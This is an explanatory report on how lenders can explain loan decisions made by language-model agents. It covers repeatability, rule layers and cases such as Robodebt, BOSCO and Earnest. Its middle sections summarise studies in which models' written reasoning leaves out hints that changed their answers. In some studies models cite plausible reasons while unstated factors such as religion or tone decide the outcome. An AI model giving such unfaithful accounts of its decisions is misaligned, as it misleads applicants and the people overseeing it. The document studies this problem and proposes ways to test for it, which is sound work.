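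To measure the effect, the company gave an open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The company then replaced the operations responsible with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 texts were identical. The deterministic versions are slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the usual software and 42 seconds with the faster of two deterministic versions.

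### What providers offer

A lender that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can use this fix. SGLang, a program that runs such models, has a deterministic mode based on the same work (LMSYS, *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, 2025).

A lender that rents a model has less control, and some providers have been removing the settings it would need. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn that requests to Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October, can fail if they set a temperature. OpenRouter, which gives customers access to many companies' models, says Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports the setting either. Even where the setting works, it doesn't guarantee identical results. Anthropic's *Method*, a documentation page for programmers, says results "will not be fully deterministic" at a temperature of zero.

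OpenAI introduced a "seed", a number that fixes the random draws, to make outputs what it calls "mostly deterministic". OpenAI also returns a fingerprint that changes when the company alters the model or its servers. Microsoft documents the same setting and warns that identical requests can still get different responses, especially long ones. A customer's post on OpenAI's forum, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, reports that OpenAI has since marked the seed as outdated in one of its interfaces and left it out of a newer one. Users in another thread, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, report that some small GPT-5 models accept only a temperature of 1.

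Providers also retire the models they rent out. Anthropic scheduled Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose version number dates from September 2025, for retirement on 30 November 2026. The Austrian phone customer in the CJEU's case on credit scores was still waiting for an explanation after more than five years. After that long, a lender that had used a rented model with a similar lifespan couldn't rerun it, even if the model had been deterministic.

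### What repeatability contributes

Repeatability makes it easier to find out what caused a refusal. If a repeatable model refuses a loan when the card balances are at 82% of the limit, and approves it when the lender changes only the balances to 30%, the lender can attribute the difference to the balances. If the model's decisions vary from run to run, the lender can still run this test, but more slowly, by running each version of the file perhaps 30 times and comparing how often the model refuses.

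Variation is a bigger problem for borderline applicants. If the model refuses the original file in 29 of 30 runs, the facts in the file largely settled the outcome. If it refuses in 16 of 30, the applicant could easily have got the loan on another run. A letter that gives card balances as the reason may still be true, since higher balances made refusal more likely, but it leaves out that chance decided the outcome. US law doesn't clearly require the lender to disclose this, but the CJEU's requirement to explain the procedure "actually applied" might.

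Setting the temperature to zero, or using the fix, hides this problem without solving it. The model would then refuse the borderline applicant every time, but an irrelevant change in the file might still reverse the decision. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) measured how often this happens with US consumers' complaints about financial companies. Two language models were told to rewrite each of 1,000 complaints in 36 styles while keeping every fact. The styles imitated writers who differed in age, education, income and location. AI systems then decided whether the consumer should get money, some other remedy or nothing.

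GPT-4o-mini made different decisions about money for two versions of the same complaint 3.8% of the time, and GPT-5-mini did so 6.3% of the time. For 22.9% of complaints, GPT-5-mini did not make the same decision for all 36 versions. Some rewrites changed a fact, but disagreement was nearly as common among those that two other models had checked and passed. GPT-4o-mini ran at temperature zero, and when Priest later resubmitted identical texts, it chose the same remedy in 97.2% of cases. Perfect repeatability would have raised that figure to 100% but would not have made the decisions less sensitive to wording. Both GPT models are fairly old, and newer ones may be more consistent.

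Some agents add another source of variation by looking up similar past cases before they decide. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) found that these cases can change a decision even when the applicant's facts and the approval criteria stay the same. Past cases marked "approve" made approval more likely. Without such marks, strong past cases made approval less likely than weak ones did, perhaps because the new applicant looked worse by comparison. If past cases contributed to the $10,000 applicant's refusal in this way, a complete explanation would have to mention those other applicants' cases. A deterministic agent that retrieved the same cases each time would repeat the refusal exactly, but its letter would still omit them.

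### How often stated reasoning mentions the real cause

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This seems an ideal source of reasons for a letter explaining a decision. To test whether it is, researchers need a case in which they already know what changed the answer.

Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested whether models' reasoning mentions hints that changed their answers. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), the researchers gave a model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at a particular answer. If the hint made the model switch to that answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so a more detailed explanation wasn't more likely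 to be honest.

Those models are from early 2025. Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, some of them from 2026, with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs, and the reasoning acknowledged them in 69.7% of those that a language model acting as judge could assess. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and it wasn't consistently higher for larger models.

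These percentages depend heavily on how researchers measure them. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its earlier result, probably in part because the hints were more explicit. Judging the same runs by a second method raised the overall average from 69.7% to 82.6%. Neither study shows how often a lender's model would leave out the real reason for a refusal, since a planted hint is an unusual influence.

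The differences between hints may matter more for AI agents. In their reasoning, the models were least likely to mention hints claiming that they had given the same answer before (35.5%) or that an expert favoured it (53.9%). Agents often pass each other similar claims. If a risk agent hands over the $10,000 application with the note "previously rated high risk", the model making the decision may follow the note but cite job tenure in its explanation.

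Young also compared the reasoning with the final answer a user sees. A keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suspects that the models suppress the information, but there is little reason to mention a hint when answering a multiple-choice question. Either way, a lender that drafts its letters from the final answer alone risks leaving out reasons the model wrote down. The full reasoning may not be available, though. Anthropic leaves it out of Claude Haiku 5.5's responses by default and offers a summary on request.

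*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found that the step from a model's stated reasoning to its answer was less faithful when the model was less certain of the answer, with rank correlations between 0.33 and 0.80. Borderline applicants, whose refusals depend most on chance, may therefore also get the least reliable reasons. Whether the answer was correct made no consistent difference to faithfulness, so a sensible decision doesn't show that its explanation is reliable.

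*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model can't get the right answer without it, as in a long calculation. But models sometimes keep writing long after their answer is settled. A loan refusal is probably closer to the second case, because a model can assess a bad credit report without writing out any steps. None of these studies measured the faithfulness of the strongest models now on sale, such as Claude Fable 5.2.

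### Incomplete reasons and false ones

Researchers disagree on whether reasoning is unfaithful if it doesn't mention a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) says it is. It also cites models that make a mistake in their written steps, never correct it, and still give the right answer, so the written steps can't be how they got there. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replies that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It adds that searching for the hint's wording can mislead, since a model may mention a hint that had no influence on its answer.

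The law also distinguishes incomplete reasons from false ones. If card balances and late payments both led to a refusal, a letter that names only the late payments is true but incomplete. It would be false to give "short time in current job" as a reason if a longer job history would have made no difference. A US lender may leave out minor factors but may never give a false reason. Most of the hint experiments measure omissions, so a model that mentions the hint 25% of the time hasn't necessarily given false reasons the other 75%. But the hint had changed the answer in all of those cases. In a credit decision, a factor with that effect would usually be a principal reason, so leaving it out would break the rule.

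*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) gives a credit example with both faults. A scoring model had put a borrower's risk of default at 94%, and a language model had to explain this from a list of each factor's contribution. The explanation omitted the largest factor by far, the size of the loan, which equalled the borrower's annual income. Three of the four claims the researchers could check also got the direction of a factor's effect wrong. For example, the explanation listed the borrower's income as a reason for the high risk, although income had lowered the estimate. These errors were easy to find because each factor's contribution was known. When a language model makes the decision itself, there is no such list to check its explanation against.

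### Loan decisions with unstated factors

In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues looked for unstated factors in language models' decisions on loans, job applications and university admissions. For loans, they gave seven models up to 2,500 synthetic applications. Another model suggested factors that might matter, such as religion or tone, and produced two versions of each application that differed only in that factor. The researchers reported a factor if its effect on approvals was statistically significant and the reasoning cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

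| Unstated factor | Models affected | Change in approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| Female applicant | 5 of 7 | +1.5 to +2.8 points |
| Good English | 3 of 7 | +2.1 to +4.8 points |
| Formal tone | 2 of 7 | +3.3 to +4.4 points |
| Minority ethnicity | 2 of 7 | +2.0 to +6.0 points |
| Minority religion | 1 of 7 | +3.7 points |

In one pair of applications, a single sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. Both explanations discussed the same debt-to-income ratio. Claude called it an insurmountable concern when refusing the application, but said the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed it when approving. A letter based on the refusal would have given the debt ratio, a plausible reason, and its reader could not have learned that religion had made the difference.

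Religion changed few decisions, so it wasn't a hidden reason for most refusals. The effects in the table also favour women and minorities, though this doesn't make them lawful. Arcuschin and colleagues warn that the rewritten applications may have differed in more than the intended factor. They tested their method by secretly instructing a model to be biased, and the method detected 85% of these planted biases.

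Other studies have found smaller effects or none. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) tested 24 model configurations on 50 cases written by clinicians and found equivalent ratings whatever the patient's race or sex. In Priest's complaints, writing style shifted decisions about money by at most half a percentage point. None of these results shows whether a lender's model is fair on that lender's loan files.

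### Finding the reasons by editing the file

If a lender can't rely on the model's own account, it can work out the reasons by experiment. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated this for language models in general. Their system finds a surprising response, edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the response recurs. In one case, Gemma 3 misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 runs. After the system renamed two misleadingly labelled variables, Gemma 3 made the mistake in one run of 30. A full investigation cost about $1 to $2, and cheaper models could do it for less than a tenth of that.

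For the $10,000 applicant, the results might look like this:

| Version of the file | Refusals in 30 runs |
|---|---|
| As submitted | 29 |
| Card balances at 30% of the limit | 11 |
| No late payments | 17 |
| Three years in the current job | 28 |
| A different first name | 29 |

The letter should give card balances and late payments as the reasons. The model's stated reason, "short time in current job", made almost no difference to the decision. The lender found this out with the same kind of rerun that works for a boosted-tree model, and didn't need to see inside the language model.

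The method is harder to use with a language model that reads free text than with a scoring model. Card balances may appear in the credit report, the bank statement and the agent's own memo, and the lender has to change them everywhere or the file will contradict itself. The lender also has to decide where to start the rerun. If it repeats only the final step, it will miss any mistake the agent made while reading the documents.

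The choice of edit can change the result too. Shanklin and colleagues describe two common tests for text. One deletes the supposed reason and checks whether the decision loses support, and the other keeps only the supposed reason and checks whether the decision still stands. Suppose the model refuses anyone with either high card balances or recent late payments, and this applicant has both. Deleting either one still leaves a refusal, so neither seems to matter under the first test. Under the second, keeping either one alone also leads to a refusal, which shows that each was enough. Both facts belong in the letter, but a lender that only deleted facts one at a time would have left them out.

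The hardest problem is knowing what to edit. A lender can test all twenty inputs of a scoring model, but it can't test every phrase in a bank statement, alone and in combination. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can find only factors that a person or a model has suggested. If the pawn shop payment was the real reason and nobody tested it, the lender might see that card balances had some effect and stop there.

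Tools for reading a model's internal activity don't yet close this gap. Karvonen and colleagues gave another AI system three kinds of these tools and asked it to predict which edits would change the model's response. It did no better than with the transcript alone. The tools often picked up both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the causal link between them.

A lender that runs its own model can get more information from each run. In a mortgage audit, *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) restricted a model to answering "A" for approve or "B" for deny and read the score it gave each letter. The difference between the two scores works much like a credit score. The lender can see how much an edit moved the model, even if the decision stayed the same, without needing 30 runs to estimate the effect. However, a model that answers with one letter writes no reasoning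 first, and it may decide differently from one that does.

### Do some groups get worse explanations?

A lender could make the same decision about two people and still explain it better to one of them. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, May 2026) tested for this in GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3 32B. It used 80 scenarios about hiring, medical triage, credit and legal judgments, each in two versions that differed only in the person's apparent gender, race, age or religion, or a combination of these. The prompt stated the decision, and the model only had to explain it. The five models produced 400 pairs of explanations.

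The effect size below is Cohen's d, calculated here as the average difference within pairs divided by the standard deviation of those differences. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| Measure | Average difference within a pair | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Reading level | 2.0 school grades | 0.86 |
| Hedging, such as "might" or "unclear" | 0.0096 weighted phrases per word | 0.81 |
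| Share of technical terms | 1.1 percentage points | 0.77 |
| Number of distinct reasons | 3.7 | 0.77 |
| Positive or negative tone, from −1 to 1 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| Variety of vocabulary, from 0 to 1 | 0.045 | 0.59 |
| How much the text changes if the model must justify the opposite decision | 0.13 | 0.57 |
| Length | 30 words | 0.46 |

All eight differences were statistically significant, but this is weak evidence of unfair treatment. Veldanda measured only the size of each gap, not which person got the longer or simpler text. Such a gap can never be negative, so almost any variation will produce a positive average. Two explanations for the same person might also differ by 30 words, but Veldanda didn't test this. The Feynman experiment shows that even identical prompts at temperature zero can produce different texts.

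The results that take the direction of the differences into account are more informative but much weaker. Explanations for women were on average 17 words longer than those for men and gave about one more reason. Explanations for Muslims gave about 1.5 fewer reasons than those for Christians and were slightly harder to read, but the religion results come from only eight scenarios. Four of the 25 directional comparisons were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about one. None of the differences between racial minorities and white people was significant.

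The choice of model mattered more. Qwen3's paired explanations differed in length by 74 words on average and Llama's by 13. Telling two of the models to ignore personal characteristics, or to explain equally well to everyone, didn't significantly reduce the differences in length or tone.

A US lender could avoid most of this, since its letter needs only short phrases such as "card balances". Longer explanations, such as those the Consumer Credit Directive calls for, leave more room for unequal treatment. One applicant might be told four things to fix and another only two, even if every reason in both letters is true.

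### The comparison with human reasons

Debevoise argues that companies can already explain most decisions by generative AI as well as people explain their own. It gives the example of a law firm that offers a student a job. Each interviewer may remember a different reason, and nobody can say how much the student's grades or body language counted. The firm can still name the main factors, the information it considered and the steps it followed, and most people would accept this as an explanation.

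A lender can match much of this with an AI agent and can describe the process better than the law firm can. It can store the instructions, the documents the agent opened and every intermediate text. Naming the main factors is harder, since even Debevoise doesn't trust a model's own account of them. The lender can identify them by experimenting on the file, at least when they are among the factors it tests.

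The reasons people give can also be rationalisations. An underwriter may distrust an applicant because of his accent but sincerely believe she is worried that he has been in his job for only nine months. US law rarely tests such explanations, whether they come from lenders or officials. If the law allows this uncertainty about people, demanding certainty about a model may seem unfair.

But the law trusts people partly because it has few alternatives. Nobody can show an underwriter the same file 30 times with different card balances and expect her to forget the earlier versions. A lender can run this test on a language model for a dollar or two. A lender that skips it and sends out the model's own explanation is asking for the trust the law gives people, even though it could have removed much of the doubt.

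People are also answerable for their reasons in ways that a model isn't. A lawyer can question an underwriter under oath, and her employer can dismiss her for lying. Putting the same questions to a model produces new text, which may be no more accurate than the original explanation.

Scale also weakens the comparison. Suppose a lender decides 100,000 applications a year and its model has an unstated preference of 3.7 percentage points, like the one for minority religions. If the preference applied to every file, it would change about 3,700 decisions. An underwriter with the same preference who handles 2,000 files would change 74, and her colleagues might lean in other directions. If several lenders rent the same model, they may all refuse the same applicant for no good reason and give the same plausible explanation. Priest cites the argument that arbitrary decisions become a distinct moral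 problem when one system makes them on a large scale.

Scale also makes a hidden factor easier to find. If the underwriter's 2,000 files were split evenly between two groups and she approved about half, chance alone could easily produce a gap of two or three points, so a 3.7-point gap wouldn't clearly stand out. Real differences between the applicants would make the gap even harder to interpret. With a model, a lender can run thousands of paired files that differ in a single sentence, and may learn more about the model's reasons than it ever knew about its underwriters'.

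The comparison therefore supports Debevoise on what a letter has to contain, but it gives much less support for treating a model's stated reasons as true until someone disproves them. If the model refuses an applicant in 29 of 30 runs, experiments can often supply reasons that are better supported than those an underwriter gives. But the lender has no such support when the model refuses an applicant in 16 of 30 runs, or when no tested fact explains the refusal. It would then need to have a person, a scoring model or a rule decide instead.

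## Placing fixed rules around the model

A lender can write fixed rules that test facts about the applicant, a score, or an action that an AI agent is about to take. This choice determines which reasons for a decision come from the rules and which still have to come from the model.

### Four designs

| Design | Reasons the rules supply | Reasons that must come from elsewhere | Coverage | Upkeep |
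|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules decide on facts that a language model extracts | All of them | None, but the model supplies the facts | Only situations the drafters thought of | Heavy, because policy changes mean new code |
| Rules apply a cut-off to a learned score | Only that the score was too low | The factors behind the score | Everyone the model can score | Light, apart from a new cut-off when the model changes |
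| A model decides and rules can block it | Those for the approvals they block | Those for every refusal by the model | Almost any file | Moderate |
| A model decides and a human signs | None | All of them | Almost any file | Staff time on every file |

A lender can use a language model to read an applicant's pay slips and bank statements and fill in fields such as "monthly income", then use ordinary code to apply fixed rules to those fields and decide on the application. Every refusal comes from a rule about a fact, so the lender knows what reason to give. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026), a catalogue of thirteen ways to combine language models with rules, includes a version in which the model also puts the rules' answer into plain words.

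The letter can still be inaccurate if a language model writes it. *Designing Trust-Aware Hybrid AI Systems with Deterministic Reasoning and LLM Explanations*, an engineering account, describes a system that kept making the same decisions but explained them differently from run to run. One explanation cited considerations that weren't in the data. The developers then had the rules produce a record of which rule had fired and on which inputs, and rejected any explanation that went beyond that record.

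The main weakness of this design is that fixed rules can miss risky combinations of facts. An applicant with card balances at 79% of the limit, debt payments at 42% of income and one late payment might pass every rule, though three near misses together could be riskier than one fact slightly over its limit. A learned score adds such facts up. Drafters can write rules for combinations, but ten yes-or-no facts can combine in 1,024 ways. Billi, Parenti and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Chain of Prompts and Memories for Accessible Symbolic Applications* that rule-based legal systems struggle with exceptions and ambiguous language, and are hard to update cheaply.

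A cut-off on a learned score avoids most of this work, but it supplies almost no reasons, as the running example shows below.

Rules that can only block a model usually apply to its actions. Brooker (2026) describes a product that enforces such rules, AgentCore Policy, which checks an agent's tool calls at a gateway before they go through. A lender could use this kind of layer to stop an agent from viewing applicants' social media accounts or approving loans above a certain amount. If the model approves an applicant and a rule overturns the approval because of a recent bankruptcy, the rule also supplies the reason to give in the denial letter.

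But if the model itself refuses the $10,000 application, no blocking rule fires, and the rule log shows only that the agent had permission to send a refusal. PolicyLayer, a firm that sells blocking rules, says its customers can list every possible outcome of a tool call, and that each check records the rule, the values it compared and the result. This information covers the decision to allow or deny the call, but not the agent's grounds for attempting it.

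Blocking rules could be more useful for explanations if lenders applied them to refusals. A rule could block the agent from sending any refusal letter that doesn't name a factor the lender has tested by changing it and rerunning the file. Those cases would go to an underwriter instead. The rule wouldn't supply any reasons itself.

In the remaining design, the only fixed rule might be that an underwriter must sign every decision letter before it goes out. If she reads the file and decides for herself, the letter can give her reasons. If she signs whatever the model proposes, the reasons are still the model's, and her signature doesn't count as meaningful human involvement under the GDPR. Reading 100,000 applications a year carefully, at 20 minutes per file, takes about 33,000 hours, or the work of roughly twenty full-time underwriters.

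### A rule that fires correctly

In the running example, the $10,000 applicant has a score of 490 and is refused under the rule "decline below 620". The comparison is correct, and anyone can repeat it years later from the stored score. The log might read "score 490, minimum 620, decline", the kind of record that sellers of rule layers promise. A lender that copied it into the letter would violate US Regulation B, under which failing to reach a qualifying score is an insufficient reason.

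The lender has to get the reasons, such as card use and late payments, from the scoring model. Those reasons would be the same if an underwriter compared 490 with 620 by eye, so the rule adds nothing to the letter.

The lender could apply factual rules, such as one on card balances, before the score cut-off. Applicants who failed one of those rules would have a ready-made reason, but everyone who passed them and then failed on the score would still need reasons from the model.

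Writing the scoring model itself out as rules wouldn't help either. A boosted-tree model with 300 trees and eight end points per tree becomes 2,400 if-then statements that nobody chose, and no single one explains the refusal.

### A rule that fires on a wrong fact

Now suppose the lender replaces the score with a handful of rules. One is "decline when debt payments exceed 43% of income". The applicant should pass it, but the agent misreads a pay slip.

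| | Correct reading | Misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | $3,400 | $2,400 |
| Monthly debt payments | $1,300 | $1,300 |
| Debt payments as a share of income | 38% | 54% |
| Result of the 43% rule | Pass | Decline |

The rule worked as intended, and the log is complete. Rerunning the rule on the stored figures gives 54% again. Rereading the documents may not help either, because most errors in MortarBench, the test of language models on bank statements, came from consistent misunderstandings. A smaller misreading would also take the ratio over 43%. With $1,300 of debt payments, that happens at any income below $3,023, so an error of $377 is enough.

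The refusal letter would give a reason such as "debt payments too high in relation to income". This is faithful in the sense that the ratio did drive the decision, and it arguably satisfies the US commentary, which calls for the factors the lender actually considered. But it describes the applicant incorrectly, and they might respond by paying off a debt that was never the problem.

The letter would be much more useful if it included the figures. An applicant can spot the mistake immediately from "we calculated your income as $2,400 a month" but not from "debt payments" alone. US law doesn't require the figures. In the EU, the controller has to tell people which of their data it used, and people can have inaccurate data corrected.

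The opposite misreading is harder to catch. If the agent reads an income of $2,400 as $3,400, an applicant whose debt payments are really 54% of income passes the rule. The lender sends no refusal letter, and the applicant has little reason to complain.

Firms that sell rule layers know that extraction can fail. The software firm MightyBot handles this with confidence scores. Its article *Why AI Agents Need Deterministic Policy Enforcement*, on a test version of its website, gives the example of a fixed rule that sends any extraction with a score below 0.85 to a human. This catches errors that get low scores, but a model that consistently misreads a type of pay slip may well give its errors high scores. AAIF's *How to build reliable AI agent systems for production* warns that a policy check can't correct a decision based on information the system should never have trusted.

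Other fixed checks don't depend on the model's confidence. The lender can compare the extracted income with deposits in the bank statement and with the figure the applicant entered on the form, and stop if they differ by more than 5%. It can also ask applicants to confirm the extracted figures before it decides. These checks do more than the 43% rule to make the letter accurate, although they don't determine the loan decision.

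### Turning a policy into code

Lending policies are rarely precise enough to run as code, so someone has to write the rules. Suppose a policy says, "Applicants whose debt payments are too high for their income should normally be declined." The drafter has to settle several questions before a computer can apply this sentence.

| Words in the policy | What the code has to settle |
|---|---|
| "debt payments" | Whether rent, child support and a partner's debts count |
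| "income" | Before or after tax, and averaged over how many months |
| "too high" | A number, such as 43% |
| "normally" | Which exceptions apply, and who can grant them |

When a drafter turns guidance into fixed rules, the easiest way to handle the word "normally" is to leave it out, but this makes the guidance absolute without anyone having decided to change the policy. The drafter then decides which rule takes precedence when two apply to the same person, tests the rules on sample cases, and records when each version was in force.

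The order of the rules can matter as much as their content. In the engineering account above, a rule about high risk ran before a rule meant to force a denial, which let the system bypass the denial in some cases. Each rule had passed its own tests, and the developers found the fault only by running whole cases through the system.

Language models can now do much of the drafting. *Legal Requirements Translation from Law* (2025) describes a method that turns legal provisions into Python code, with separate parts for rules, exemptions and references, so that lawyers can inspect the code and test whether it matches the law. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) does something similar for policy documents. Its rules came close to those that people wrote, but they could be incomplete or wrong where the wording was ambiguous or depended on context. Its rule format may also be too simple for some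 conditions, such as those involving time.

Measured results range from perfect to poor, depending on the task. In *Hybrid AI Patterns*, a model drafted a rule from a single policy sentence five times. All five final rules passed all six hidden test cases, though two drafts first needed a repair for the same syntax error. In a larger test with 36 drafts for 12 policies, the model repaired 8 of 15 faulty drafts within two attempts when given ordinary error messages, and 14 of 15 when given messages that included the fix.

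These are mostly errors that stop the code from running, so the drafter can't miss them. Code that runs but means something else is much worse. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on a model's attempts to translate four short statements into code. Only one translation was correct, but the other three also ran, looked plausible and passed as correct. One contained a check that was true whatever the facts were. Another concerned a satellite, and the study notes that the programming language's distance function ignores height, so it gives a distance of zero between a point 400 kilometres up and the ground directly below. The model dates from January 2024, and newer ones will do better, but a lender can't detect this kind of error just by seeing that the code runs.

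Whole statutes are harder to translate than single sentences. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) had models translate tax cases into a language for logical rules. When the models also had to translate the statute, the larger ones all solved at least 10% of the cases, so some may have failed on up to 90%. OpenAI's o3 got its best results when it translated both. Performance rose sharply with model size, so current models would probably do much better. The paper acknowledges that relying on hand-made translations of the statute, as its other approach did, is a significant constraint.

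Checking a large set of rules is a task for ordinary software. In *Hybrid AI Patterns*, a simple checking program found every structural fault the researchers had planted. When language models reviewed the same material with 64 rules, they found an unreachable rule (one that can never fire because an earlier rule always catches the case) in only 2 or 3 of 10 attempts. But the checking program can't tell whether a rule matches the policy, so it would miss an error such as a drafter typing 34% instead of 43%.

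Finding errors of meaning requires an independent source of right answers. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) points out that researchers have usually compared legal code with the administration's own program, a calculator or another translation. Such comparisons can catch some errors. When researchers encoded French family benefits in Catala, a programming language for law, their results matched the official simulator and revealed that OpenFisca, another encoding, had left out a rule. But if the official program gets the law wrong, a translation that matches it will be wrong too. The study therefore grades rules against records of real outcomes, including insurers' decisions, and accounts for which version of the law applied to each case.

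A lender can use its underwriters' past decisions in the same way, although these contain mistakes too. If a language model drafts the rules, the lender may also lose the AI Act's exclusion for rules that only people defined.

### Robodebt: simple arithmetic

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, used a fixed rule that produced hundreds of thousands of unlawful debts. Welfare payments depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office's data contained only totals for longer periods, usually a year. The government spread each total evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the person couldn't explain the difference, the government demanded money back.

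A person might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, lose the job, and truthfully report no income while on benefits for the other half. The yearly total of A$13,000 averages A$500 over 26 fortnights. By this calculation, the person concealed A$500 in every fortnight on benefits.

The government conceded in court in November 2019 that it had no legal basis for a debt it had calculated this way. In 2021, the judge who approved a class action settlement put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from some 433,000 people. A royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023.

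Robodebt's rule was deterministic, and one sentence could have explained it: "We divided your yearly income by 26." That explanation would have been accurate and would have shown why the decision was unlawful. Officials had previously checked discrepancies in the data by hand, but Robodebt removed much of that work. The rule then falsely assumed equal income every fortnight for everyone whose income varied during the year.

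### BOSCO: a red flag without a reason

Spain gives vulnerable households a discount on their electricity bills. Electricity companies enter an applicant's details into a government program called BOSCO, which checks them against official records and returns a green or red flag. According to Spain's Supreme Court (Tribunal Supremo, *Sentencia núm. 1.119/2025*, 2025), the companies must follow the flag, so BOSCO in effect decides. Spain's data protection authority also classed BOSCO's output as an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR.

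BOSCO is about as close to a pure rule layer as a real system gets, since its code is meant to translate the regulations on the discount. Yet it gives a reason only when it can't complete the check, not when it finds that someone doesn't qualify. The Court saw some sense in not telling the electricity company more than it needs to know, but found that applicants had no other way to learn the reasons.

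The translation also contained mistakes, according to the Spanish transparency organisation Civio. Its *Towards transparency of automated decisions* says Civio revealed in 2019 that errors in BOSCO were keeping eligible people from getting the discount. In court, Civio said the program had wrongly turned down widows and required large families to give a consent that the regulations didn't mention.

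Civio had asked for the source code in 2018. The government released a technical specification and other documents but withheld the code, citing intellectual property and the risk of attacks on the system. Two lower courts sided with the government, but in September 2025 the Tribunal Supremo overturned their decisions and ordered it to give Civio the code. The court held that a description of how the program works wasn't enough, because only the code would let anyone check whether the program follows the regulations. It also said that the duty to give reasons applies to automated decisions by public authorities, and that the reasons for such a decision lie in the parameters of the code. Errors in an automated system multiply, and the program's opacity makes them harder to find.

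The judgment rests on Spain's freedom of information law, so it doesn't give each applicant a right to a personal explanation. The Court noted that the GDPR's duty to explain the logic of a decision differs from a duty to disclose source code. A widow whom BOSCO turned down would need to know which condition she had failed, and she could hardly learn that from a copy of the program.

BOSCO nevertheless offers some support for human-written rules. Outsiders who get its code can compare it with the regulations line by line. They couldn't do this with a neural network's weights, even if the government released them. But this advantage depends on access to the code, which Civio reported it still didn't have at the end of 2025. Civio listed enforcing the ruling among its goals for 2026. Vink (2026), in *Hidden automated decisions for social services*, reports that Civio is preparing to use the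 judgment to request access to other algorithms, including some used in social security and public employment services.

### Earnest: automatic denials and a drop-down menu

In 2025 the student loan company Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle an investigation into its lending. The *Assurance of Discontinuance* from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office contains the allegations, which Earnest denies.

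Earnest used "knockout rules", which automatically rejected applicants who didn't meet certain conditions. Until June 2023, one of these rules denied every applicant who was neither a citizen nor a green card holder. It ran before the full application, so Earnest never assessed whether these people could repay. The rule was consistent and easy to explain in a letter, but the Attorney General alleged that it was an unfair practice and that it risked discriminating by national origin, contrary to ECOA.

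Earnest's model for refinancing student loans was originally a readable scorecard whose variables and weights people had chosen. One variable was the average loan default rate at the applicant's college. The Attorney General alleged that this variable discriminated by making Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to lose points.

The company's denial letters had a different problem. Employees who turned someone down had to choose one to three reasons from a drop-down menu. At various times the menu lacked reasons that had counted against applicants, including some about their education, so employees picked another reason from the menu. Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons. When that model failed to give a specific reason, an employee had to work out why the scoring model had denied the loan, without any insight into how it had reached that decision.

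The menu was a fixed rule about what a letter could say, and it produced false reasons. The employees could sign their names to a reason but had no way to find the right one, so having a human sign doesn't by itself solve the problem of explanation.

The settlement deals with rules and models separately. Earnest had to stop using the green card rule, keep an inventory of its knockout rules with their thresholds and dates, test them for discrimination every year, and make someone responsible for them. For its notices, it must have methods to ensure that it uses interpretable models and can check the accuracy of each reason in every letter. The interpretability requirement goes further than anything in ECOA or Regulation B, but it binds only Earnest and does not require the final decision to come from a human-written rule.

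### Must identical cases get identical outcomes?

Sellers of rule layers often base their case on consistency rather than on the need to give reasons. The article on the test version of MightyBot's website argues that fair lending laws require lenders to treat borrowers in similar situations similarly. It concludes that a system that gives two identical applications different outcomes "fails that test on its face", and that only fixed rules can prevent this. MightyBot's *How Policy-Driven AI Agents Differ from ReAct Agents*, however, claims only "more predictable outcomes".

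The duties to explain credit decisions don't support the stronger claim, because they concern the reasons for a decision about one applicant, not what would have happened to an identical applicant.

ECOA prohibits discrimination, but if a language model refuses one of two identical applicants purely by chance, no trait such as race or sex played a part. Still, the lender may have trouble proving that. If the applicant it refused is Black and the one it approved is white, the two decisions look like evidence of discrimination. MightyBot's article also makes the more modest point that variation creates the appearance of unequal treatment, and that appearance is a good reason for a lender to want consistency.

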